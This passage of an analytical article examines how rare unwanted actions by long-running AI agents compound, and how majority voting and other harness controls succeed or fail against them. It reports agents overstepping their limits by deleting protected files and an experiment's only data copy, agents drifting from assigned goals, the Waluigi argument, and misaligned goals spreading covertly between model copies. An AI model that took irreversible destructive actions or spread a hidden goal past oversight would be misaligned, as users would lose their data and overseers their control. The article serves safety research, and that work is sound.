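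An agent's success also depends heavily on the task. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Much of what looks like a small random chance of failure is therefore closer to case B, in which the agent almost always fails at some tasks.

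### Sudden breakdowns

Experiments that lengthen a task step by step can test the shape of the decline more directly. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built HORIZON, a benchmark that adds subtasks to existing tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As subtasks were added, success held up or fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. If each added subtask had the same independent chance of failure, it would have multiplied the success rate by the same factor. The drop came after very few subtasks on websites and with the robots, and later with operating systems and databases.

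In one failure that HORIZON describes, an agent is told not to modify sensitive system files, but much later it writes and runs a script that deletes one, even though the instruction is still in its context. The chance of such a deletion may be much lower at step 10 than at step 500, so a rate measured in short runs could understate the risk in a long one. HORIZON tested 2025 models, however, and newer ones may fail later in a run or in other ways.

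Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that independent compounding is a useful null model, or baseline for comparing data, but not a confirmed law. They cite Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly linked to how full the model's context was. As in case C, the failures were concentrated in a minority of runs, so an average error rate per step would overstate the errors in a typical run and greatly understate those in the derailed runs.

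## When one rare step makes the next more likely

A sampled action affects later steps because it stays in the agent's history and changes the environment. If a coding agent frees disk space by deleting a folder without asking, it becomes more likely to do so again the next time space runs short, because language models tend to continue a text the way it began. The missing folder can also cause new problems. For example, a test that needs a file from it will fail, and the agent might respond by fabricating a replacement file.

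Each effect needs its own remedy, since restoring the folder from a backup leaves the precedent in the history.

*Stickiness* is how much more likely a behavior is at the next step once it has occurred. The formulas for independent steps assume no stickiness, but measurements of real runs show a great deal of it.

### Mistakes that follow mistakes

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, did command-line tasks (which they call computer use) or analyzed biological data. The software and command-line runs averaged about 30 steps and used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

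In those two groups, every step is labeled correct or wrong. A step counts as wrong if it does more than read information, was a bad choice given the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path to a solution. Two annotators separately located the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was good but imperfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

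After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4 and 58.1 percent, about 14 and 11 times as high. The wrong steps were mistakes rather than misaligned acts. The most common mistake was a strategy that could not solve the task, and many of the others were invalid or repeated commands.

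Agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of runs that contained a first mistake. The rate was 72 percent in software engineering and 19 percent in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, because a failing test exposes a software error even when the agent's reasoning misses it. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference within either group. In computer use, agents recovered 18 percent of the time when they noticed the mistake and 16 percent when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings directional because the samples are small, and their paper is a draft with some unfilled placeholders.

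Runs could also count as solved when the agent had done damage. In one solved run, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. A language model that audited all the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and 75 percent of them irreversible. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. More than half of the 65 actions were at steps labeled correct, so the measured tendency of one mistake to make another more likely can't be assumed to apply to harmful actions.

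Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to judge the steps of a run. When an agent attempts a task several times, Scout scores the attempts and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Compared with a single attempt, this raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on a set of command-line tasks, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on software repairs and from 50.1 to 53.2 percent on biological data analysis, a field absent from Scout's training. The largest gain was measured on only 89 tasks. Picking among attempts discards a run that went wrong early, along with every error that followed. It doesn't undo the discarded run's actions, so each attempt needs its own copy of the environment.

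### A two-state chain

These figures are enough to build a simple model of a run, in which each step is either correct or wrong and its chances depend only on the step before. Write *a* for the chance that a step is wrong after a correct one, *b* for the chance that it is wrong after a wrong one, and *w* for the long-run share of wrong steps. Over a long run, the agent must enter bad stretches as often as it leaves them, so (1 − *w*)*a* = *w*(1 − *b*). Therefore

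*w* = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*)

A bad stretch ends at each step with probability 1 − *b*, so its average length is 1/(1 − *b*) steps.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (*a*) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (*b*) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps (*w*) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps in the data | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average length of a bad stretch | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |

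The predicted and actual shares are close, but this is weak support for the model. Any sequence of steps with the same values of *a* and *b* would have about the same share of wrong steps, because every bad stretch that starts also ends unless the run stops first.

A better test is to count the runs without any wrong steps. If every run followed the chain, about 18 percent of 31-step computer-use runs would have no wrong steps. In the data, where runs average 31 steps, 1,022 of 1,851 runs (55 percent) had none. Short runs account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Wrong steps seem to be concentrated in certain runs, which suggests that some tasks are harder for the agent than others.

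Differences in difficulty between runs can look like stickiness. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten each step has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, that in the tenth run each step has a 50 percent chance, and that no step affects any other. If these runs were pooled, a wrong step would follow a wrong one 37 percent of the time and a correct one 4.6 percent of the time. Such differences probably explain some of the effect that Rahman and colleagues measured. The chain may also be too simple in other ways, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs.

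### Taking over a drifted run

Giving an agent the same task with and without a bad history can show whether the history itself matters. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for goal drift, an agent's departure from its assigned goal. Agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions instead. With no prior history, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

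The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been reliable on their own, generally moved further from the goal. Because the task and the pressure were the same as in their own runs, the inherited run must have caused the difference. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

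In a longer version, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximizing profit. Models that took over after GPT-4o-mini had missed the change usually recognized the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but most failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. The earlier error stayed in the environment even though the models' new choices were correct.

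In its simplest version, the experiment used one drifted run and ten repetitions per setting. An inherited history had a quite different effect in a second environment, a hospital emergency room, so its effect depends heavily on the task.

### Isolated acts and sustained plans

Some harms require only one action, while others require several in sequence. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, and would do serious damage only by taking three in a row. For example, it might find a password it has no permission to use, log in to another team's system and alter the files there.

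If the steps are independent, the chance that three given consecutive steps are all unwanted is one in a billion. A run of 10,000 steps has about 10,000 places where such a sequence could begin, so the chance that one occurs somewhere in the run is about 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that each unwanted action is followed by another 40 percent of the time. The chance that a sequence of at least three unwanted actions begins at a given step is 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.00016. Over 10,000 steps, an average of 1.6 such sequences occur, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 80 percent. But the average rate of unwanted actions rises only from 0.1 to 0.17 percent, so a test that measures this rate would show little change.

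For a sequence of *k* actions in a run of *T* steps, with per-step rate *p* and chance of continuing *q*, the probability is approximately 1 − e^(−*Tpq*^(*k*−1)), as long as unwanted steps remain a small share of the run. With the same rate and run length as above:

| Chance that an unwanted action is followed by another | 3 in a row | 10 in a row | 30 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 0.001% | practically zero | practically zero |
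| 40% | 80% | 0.26% | practically zero |
| 60% | 97% | 9.6% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 98% | 37% |

The frequency of long plans therefore depends mostly on the chance that one unwanted action leads to another. Halving the rate at which unwanted sequences begin halves the expected number of ten-action sequences, while halving the chance of continuing at each step divides it by 512. So a check that catches half of unwanted actions can prevent long plans far more effectively than single harmful acts, provided that catching one action ends the sequence.

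The 40 percent in this example comes from mistakes, and nobody has shown that it applies to misconduct. Three wrong steps in a row are often an agent repeating a command that doesn't work, whereas the steps of a plan must serve the same goal. But those steps don't need to be consecutive. An agent that has written its intention in a notes file could return to it after 200 ordinary steps, and the calculation would miss this.

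Menon and colleagues note that agents have trouble keeping to a goal over a long history, which currently limits the risk from deception, and that agents that resist drift better could pose a greater threat. *Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the stock-trading experiment, also links greater coherence to a greater risk of scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. It found more drift in tasks that required agents to adapt over long periods, and attributed part of this drift to a growing tendency to copy patterns as the history lengthened.

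### The Waluigi effect

In 2023, writers on AI safety discussed an argument that chatbots would eventually fall into an unwanted role and stay there. They called this behavior the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's mischievous counterpart in Nintendo's games. The argument has four steps.

1. A model trained on human writing can continue the words of many kinds of character. Given a conversation, it in effect assigns a probability to each character who might be speaking.
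2. A description of an honest, helpful assistant also fits a character who is only pretending to be one, and fiction has many such characters. The pretender therefore keeps some probability.
3. A pretender can behave well for a long time, but a sincere assistant never behaves badly. Good replies leave both possible, while one bad reply nearly rules out the sincere assistant.
4. The conversation can therefore turn from the sincere role to the pretender's at any point but almost never turns back. If it lasts long enough, it will turn.

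Critics objected that good replies do count as evidence. Suppose a sincere assistant always answers A, a pretender answers A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds that the speaker is sincere, so after ten of them the chance that the speaker is a pretender is 1 in 1,025. The chance that a B ever appears is at most one half, however long the conversation lasts. As in case C, some runs are bad from the start, and a long record of good behavior suggests that a run isn't one of them.

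Defenders replied that a model can process only a limited amount of text. If its input holds only the last ten replies, the pretender's probability can't fall below 1 in 1,025, and the next reply has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. If a pretender who has answered B keeps doing so, the input soon contains only Bs and the model never switches back. Over 99 percent of conversations would then switch within 10,000 replies. The example is artificial, but harnesses do shorten the histories of long runs.

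Other objections concern the claim that a model rarely recovers after a bad reply. Fiction also has good characters who pretend to be bad, so a user can try to bring a model back by suggesting that it was only pretending. Some users reported that ChatGPT returned to normal after a single harmful answer, although they hadn't tested this systematically. Training on conversations in which an assistant corrects its own small lapses could also make recovery more likely. The argument's main proponent later accepted that a model won't inevitably turn bad, and that it can get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word endlessly.

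*thoughts on the waluigi effect* disputes the related claim that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Its objection covers traits that are simple and already common in the training text. If the model is already familiar with both honesty and dishonesty, training it toward honesty shouldn't make dishonesty easier to bring out.

### Drift in conversations and coding sessions

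Later experiments found that a model's manner does change over a conversation, though not always toward its opposite. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews that work and describes an alternative account, in which a model without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most. If so, an agent working alone for hours could drift toward its most common behavior.

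Drift also depends on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant manner from other characters. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations per topic with Qwen 3 32B, each up to 15 turns long. Qwen drifted far from its usual manner in conversations about the user's emotional problems or AI self-awareness, but only slightly during coding and writing.

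Long coding sessions can nevertheless change how a model talks. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. They paused a session at various points, copied its history and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model given meaningless filler text as its history would say it had no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python. With the real history, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than with filler on a four-point scale of how closely answers kept to the usual assistant manner.

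The change was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily afterward. Summarizing the history didn't reliably remove it. Histories from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change doesn't seem to come from anything specific the agent did. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, although control experiments suggest other short exchanges might also work.

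This counts against the idea that an unwanted role is hard to leave, at least when someone steps in. In an unattended run, the harness would have to supply the reminder. However, Ding and colleagues measured tone and simple matters such as following a format, and a model that says it likes Python is very different from one that sabotages its user. A reminder might not work as well on a role that involves hiding from the user.

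### Spread through a deployment

A rare behavior can also outlast the run in which it began. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that this is the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers' aims, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time.

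In its account, a model that behaves well in nearly all situations might adopt an ambitious, harmful goal in a few, for example when given an unusually ambitious real-world task. Tests before release could miss this because the situation is rare or arises only in real use. An agent has no reason to preserve most chance behaviors, but it does have reason to preserve a long-term goal, since it can achieve more if other copies of the model pursue the goal too. It might therefore pass the goal on through shared code, memory files or the internet, or by interfering with what other copies receive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that the initial goal might even arise by chance in a single instance.

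A tendency can spread without a plan. A model might simply continue one that it finds in its context, much as Qwen3-235B continued the drifted trading run. Redwood Research gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X and spread this trait through the internet.

Whether such a trait dies out or grows depends on *R*, a term from epidemiology that here means the average number of other instances each affected instance passes the trait to. If *R* is 0.5, each original case leads to an average of two cases in total, counting itself, so spread only doubles a rare problem. If *R* is above one, a single case can grow until something stops it. A test that samples separate runs can estimate how often the trait arises, but it can't measure *R*.

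Anthropic (2026) discussed the spread of goals in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's summary, Anthropic mainly argued that the model couldn't plan carefully and covertly enough to spread a goal without someone noticing fairly quickly. Redwood Research largely agreed but expected this limitation to disappear as models improved. In a separate post, Redwood Research reports that Anthropic also argued its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. This argument applies better to misalignment present at release than to goals that first arise in use.

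Redwood Research considered two further replies. One is that if earlier models never tried to spread a goal, a slightly stronger model used in similar ways probably won't either. Redwood Research found this reasonable only when the new model and its uses closely resemble the old ones, and doubted that developers would keep seeing no attempts. The other is that attempts would occur at random, so developers would catch clumsy ones before any succeeded. Redwood Research answered that a misaligned model might try only when it saw a good opportunity, and that stopping earlier attempts wouldn't guarantee stopping later ones. It recommended that developers assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use.

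There is still little evidence on whether one rare step makes the next more likely. *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* sets out a framework for testing how misalignment spreads, and its author is working with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute to build an evaluation of several ways it could spread.

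## Why a majority vote follows the most common behavior

A harness can keep some rare steps out of an agent's history by taking a majority vote among parallel samples. The vote protects well against some rare behaviors and not at all against others, depending on how likely the behavior is in that situation.

### Three votes out of five

The coding agent in case A has a 1 percent chance of deleting files without asking in each situation. The harness draws five samples from the same situation, labels each one "deletes without asking" or "does something else", and deletes the files only if at least three samples have the first label.

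The probability that three particular samples propose deletion and the other two don't is 0.01³ × 0.99². There are ten ways to choose three samples out of five, so the probability of exactly three deletions is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098. The probability of exactly four is 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99, or about 0.00000005, and five deletions are rarer still. The total is about 0.00000985, or roughly 1 in 100,000, so a majority vote for deletion is about a thousand times rarer than a single sample proposing it.

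For an odd number of samples *n* and a probability *p* per sample, the general formula is the binomial sum

P(majority) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. When *p* is small, the first term accounts for almost the whole sum, so a vote of five gives about 10*p*³. Halving the chance per sample therefore makes the deletion eight times rarer after the vote. At 1 percent per sample, a vote of three lets a deletion through about once in 3,400 votes, and a vote of nine about once in 82 million.

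### The threshold at one half

The same formula works against the user when the unwanted behavior is common.

| Chance per sample | After a vote of 5 | After a vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | practically zero |
| 10% | 0.86% | 0.00002% |
| 30% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote makes a behavior rarer when its chance per sample, *p*, is below one half and more common when *p* is above one half. At exactly one half, the vote changes nothing. The table is symmetric because the vote counts proposals whether or not they are good. Taking more samples strengthens the effect, because the share of samples that propose deletion tends to get closer to *p*, and the vote depends only on whether that share is above one half. When *p* is close to one half, a large effect takes many samples. A behavior with a 40 percent chance per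 sample still wins 32 percent of votes with five samples and 15 percent of votes with 25.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the part of this result that covers voters who are usually right in 1785, in a study of decisions by juries and assemblies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement for voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance above one half of being correct, and the voters' successes are independent, the chance that the majority is correct rises with each increase in the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is more often wrong than right, the same reasoning shows that a larger jury is less likely to be correct.

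Real jurors violate the independence premise even when they vote in secret, because they have heard the same witnesses and share many of the same assumptions. A lying witness can mislead all of them. The encyclopedia article describes a resulting dilemma. Among cases with identical evidence, the jurors' remaining differences may well be independent, but for some sets of evidence most jurors will be wrong. Across all cases, jurors may usually be right, but their errors are correlated.

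Samples from a language model fit this description closely. When the software sends the model the same text five times and samples with fresh randomness each time, the five replies are independent given that text. But because they all depend on the same text, a situation that misleads one sample may mislead the others too. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) treat repeated sampling from one model as an instance of the theorem and warn that real AI advisers are rarely independent.

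A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for misleading evidence. Under its assumptions, a very large jury's chance of being right is the probability that the evidence favors the truth, plus half the probability that it favors neither side. For an agent, the corresponding limit is the share of situations in which the good behavior is more likely than not, and extra samples cannot raise that limit.

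### The vote in cases A, B and C

The three idealized cases have the same average rate of deletions, 1 percent, but a vote of five affects them quite differently.

| | One sample | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: 1% chance in every situation | 1% | 0.001% |
| Case B: certain in 1% of situations | 1% | 1% |
| Case B, but 95% likely in those situations | 0.95% | 0.999% |
| Case C: samples share the affected run's history | 1% | 1% |
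| Case C: samples come from separate runs | 1% | 0.001% |

In case A, voting almost eliminates the deletion. In case B, a nearly full disk makes all five samples propose deletion, so the vote approves it. Taking a hundred samples would give the same result.

Real triggers are rarely perfectly reliable, and voting can then make the problem slightly worse. Suppose the agent deletes files 95 percent of the time when the disk is nearly full, which happens in 1 percent of situations, and never otherwise. With a single sample, the agent deletes files in 0.95 percent of situations. With five samples, at least three are deletions 99.88 percent of the time when the disk is nearly full, so the overall rate rises to 0.999 percent. The rate rises because the vote overrides the occasional sample in which the agent would have behaved well. Voting helps a little when the trigger is weaker. If 2 percent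 of situations each carry a 40 percent chance of deletion, the overall rate falls from 0.8 percent to 0.63 percent with five samples and 0.31 percent with 25.

In case C, the result depends on whether the samples share the same earlier reasoning. If the agent's first reasoning described its job as clearing out the project, and the harness later draws five samples from a context that includes this sentence, they will all propose deletion. If the harness instead starts five separate runs, usually none of them will contain the sentence, and it is likely that at most one will. The harness then has to compare finished results, because separate runs soon reach different points in the work.

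The link to correlation has a simple formula, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to groups of agents. If *N* voters each have probability *p*, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, then the share of votes has variance

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

With no correlation, as in case A, this variance shrinks toward zero as voters are added. With perfect correlation, as in case B, it stays at 0.0099 for any number of voters, which equals the variance among situations from the earlier decomposition.

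A harness might break the correlation by polling different models, if they don't all have the same trigger. In tests of knowledge and judgment, this has worked less well than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that panels of models grading other models' output fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the accuracy that independent voting would give. These are mistakes about facts and quality, so they are only indirect evidence about whether two agents would delete files in the same circumstances.

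Agreement among the samples doesn't show that the agreed action is a good one. Sasahara and colleagues note that a unanimous vote looks the same whether the voters are all right or all wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined hard science questions on which voting made small models less accurate, and found that the level of agreement couldn't identify the questions where a vote would help. Disagreement can also be misleading. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent voters who are each right 90 percent of the time almost always produce a correct majority, yet at least two of them dissent about 61 percent of the time.

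### When no option has a majority

So far the harness has sorted every proposal into one of two kinds. But agents produce free text, and many systems use a plurality vote, which picks the most frequent proposal even if it has less than half of the votes. Researchers often call this self-consistency when the samples are reasoned answers to a question, and many papers also call it a "majority vote".

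Suppose that the agent deletes the files in 40 percent of samples, always with the same command. In the other 60 percent it asks the user or leaves the files alone, but it words this response in ten different ways, each with a 6 percent chance. If the harness compares proposals word for word, deletion is the most common one by far. With five samples and ties broken at random, deletion wins about 64 percent of the time. With 25 samples it wins more than 95 percent of the time. A strict majority rule would choose deletion in only 32 percent of votes of five, because deletion would need at least three votes. That rule would also often produce no winner, so the harness would need a fallback, such as asking the user.

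*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general guarantee for plurality votes. If the most common answer is ahead of the next one by a margin γ, and the model has *m* possible answers, then *K* independent samples return the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (*m* − 1)e^(−*K*γ²/2)

Here *m* is 11 and γ is 0.34, so a plurality vote over 100 samples returns the deletion at least 97 percent of the time. The guarantee is loose and gives no useful bound for 25 samples, but it shows that the vote converges on the most common answer, whatever that answer is.

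The most common behavior therefore depends on which outputs count as the same. If the harness counts all ten polite wordings together, the good behavior has 60 percent and deletion has 40. If five of the wordings ask for permission, five leave the files alone, and the harness counts these as separate actions, they have 30 percent each and deletion wins again. A coarser grouping, such as whether the proposal destroys anything, puts deletion back in the minority. *Which Answers Agree* (2026) describes the same issue for test answers, where a normalization rule decides which outputs count as the same answer. The rule must not use knowledge of which answers are correct. For actions, the designer has to decide in advance which differences matter, for example whether moving a folder to the trash counts as deleting it.

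Scattering can also help the user when it spreads the errors across different wrong answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes a set of problems where a model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of them, but the correct answer was its most common one on 45 percent. A plurality vote could in principle get that 45 percent right. This advantage disappears if the errors all land on one wrong answer. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course* (2026) shows that the vote's accuracy depends on both how often the model is right and how its errors divide among the wrong answers. It also shows that once any wrong answer is more common than the correct one, a large enough vote will almost never be correct.

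With few samples, an answer can win a plurality with very few votes. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) drew five samples per question from two small models, which gave an average of 3.8 and 3.0 different answers. The winner had at most two of the five votes on 72 percent of questions for the first model and 47 percent for the second. These winners accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the cases in which voting did harm. In 42 to 67 percent of the harmful cases, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost. Compressing the models to use less memory made their answers more varied and wins with so few votes more common. These were small models answering set questions, but an agent's proposals vary in wording at least as much as short answers do.

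### The Hot Mess study

Voting can help a long-running agent only if its failures differ from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for several models and tasks to find out whether capable AIs that fail consistently pursue a wrong goal or behave erratically.

They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

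Bias measures how far the model's average behavior over many attempts is from the intended behavior. Variance measures how much single attempts scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is zero if the model makes the same error every time, and close to one if the errors are nearly all scatter.

An attempt scores 1 if the agent deletes the files and 0 if it doesn't, and the target is 0. If deletion has probability *p*, the average score is *p*, so the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to a total error of *p*, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of the error, is 1 − *p*. In case A, *p* is 0.01, so the error-incoherence is 0.99. In case B, the agent deletes every time in the situations that trigger it and never in the rest, so the error-incoherence is zero.

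The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all released by the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from the GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge) benchmarks, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question or repair. For the repairs, they recorded which of the software's tests passed in each attempt. For the multiple-choice questions, they also varied the example questions at the start of the prompt, so the variance there reflects both the prompt and random sampling.

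Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers first found higher error-incoherence on questions that took more reasoning on average. Since harder questions take more reasoning, they also split the attempts at each question at the median length and compared the two halves. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more inconsistent. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions. Asking a model to reason longer, through a setting the developer provides, had a much smaller effect and usually reduced error-incoherence slightly.

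The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, and the results were quite noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error came from variance.

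Hägele and colleagues then tested whether combining attempts reduces variance. They asked o4-mini for 320 answers to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged the probabilities in groups of *E* answers. For *E* up to 32, the variance fell as 1/*E*, as expected for independent samples, and the bias stayed the same.

Averaging samples leaves the model's average opinion unchanged, while a vote moves the outcome toward the most common answer. If each sample has a 30 percent chance of choosing a certain wrong option, the average over many samples gives that option a probability of about 30 percent, but a large vote between it and the right answer almost never chooses it. If the chance is 70 percent, the vote increases the bias by choosing the wrong option almost every time. The experiment therefore confirms that independent samples cancel scatter, but its finding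 that bias stays constant applies to averaging, not voting.

The researchers call ensembling, their term for combining attempts, impractical for agents' "action loops in the world, since state can typically not be reset". Variance also tends to accumulate over a run unless something corrects it. In their blog post on the study, they write more cautiously that ensembling may be impractical where actions are irreversible. Their experiment did not test whether a harness can instead vote on each action before carrying it out.

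### Disputes over the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, RobertM objects that error-incoherence doesn't measure how large or harmful the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have a very high error-incoherence, but that wouldn't show that it was incapable of pursuing a harmful goal. The formula for a single behavior supports this objection. Error-incoherence is 1 − *p*, so any behavior that occurs in fewer than half of attempts counts as mostly variance, however purposeful each occurrence is. An agent that carried out a careful plan of sabotage in one run out of ten would have an error-incoherence of 0.9.

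One of the study's authors agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study hadn't examined whether errors within a single run are correlated. This matters for case C, where each affected run deletes files at every step. Its error-incoherence, measured over many restarts, is still 0.99, the same as in case A.

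In another reply, one of the paper's authors accepted that the original blog post had been sloppy and said the team had revised it, but defended the research. The author argued that if a model's bad behavior is mostly variance, its instances are less likely to pursue the same wrong goal together, which would be a much better situation. This is a fair point when separate runs vote, because the good runs can outvote a bad one. A user who starts only one run doesn't have this protection, and the previous section's evidence on stickiness suggests that one run can go wrong for many steps.

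They also disagreed about model size. RobertM argued that in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The author replied that larger models were less coherent in two of the three main settings, though one of these was a survey that asked people to rank animals, institutions and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The revised post calls the relationship inconsistent, and the author considered the effect of task length much more robust.

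*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions even that effect. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long chain can make a plausible case for more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question format, whichever model gave them. Comparing attempts at the same question, as the study did, doesn't rule this out. The objection applies less directly to the software repairs, which have no short list of options, but repairs that need more actions may also offer more ways to fail.

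Another post, *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines agents that lose track of an instruction over a long history, agents that never look for information they need, and agents whose values are wrong for the situation. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, then letting the agent ask for more information, to see which failures disappear. The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the scatter in long runs but reports no test. If so, a vote late in such a run would help little, because every sample would start from the same long history, in which the instruction no longer has much effect.

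## Voting before every step of a long run

Software can cut off a model's rare behavior at three points in an agent's work. It can restrict which tokens the model may produce, compare several proposals before the agent takes its next step, or compare the results after running the whole task several times.

### Tokens, finished runs and proposed steps

A low temperature makes improbable tokens rarer, and truncated sampling removes them entirely. The most common form, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, and draws only from those. With a threshold of 95 percent, if three tokens have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, it keeps the first two and never draws the third. This adds almost no computation, because the software still draws only one sample.

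However, a rare behavior can consist entirely of common tokens. Suppose an agent deletes files only if it samples five particular tokens in a row, each with a 40 percent chance. The deletion has a probability of 0.4^5, or about 1 percent, but truncated sampling keeps all five tokens. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, had models propose terminal commands at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. The proposals still included malformed commands and repeats of failed commands.

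Comparing finished runs can remove an error from the result, but it doesn't undo what the other runs did, and the same is true when Scout chooses among several attempts. If each of five runs has a 1 percent chance of emailing a customer by mistake, there is a 4.9 percent chance that at least one of them will, whichever result the harness keeps. Giving each run its own copy of the environment is often impossible. As Bhandari and colleagues point out, an agent working on someone's own computer usually has only that environment.

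A behavior that is rare at each step can be common among finished runs. Suppose an agent could delete a certain folder at any of 1,000 steps, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each time. About 63 percent of finished runs will have deleted it, so if we sample five finished runs, a majority will have deleted it about 74 percent of the time. If we instead sample five actions at a single step, a majority will be deletions only about once in 100 million times.

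In step-level voting, the harness samples several proposals for the next action and carries out only the winner. The losing proposals are just text, so there is nothing to reset.

Voting before each step answers part of the objection by Hägele and colleagues that combining attempts is impractical because an agent usually can't reset its environment. It doesn't help in case B, where most samples propose the same harmful action, or in case C, where the samples share a history that has already gone wrong. It also doesn't help when an action has effects the model couldn't foresee.

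### The voted rate over a long run

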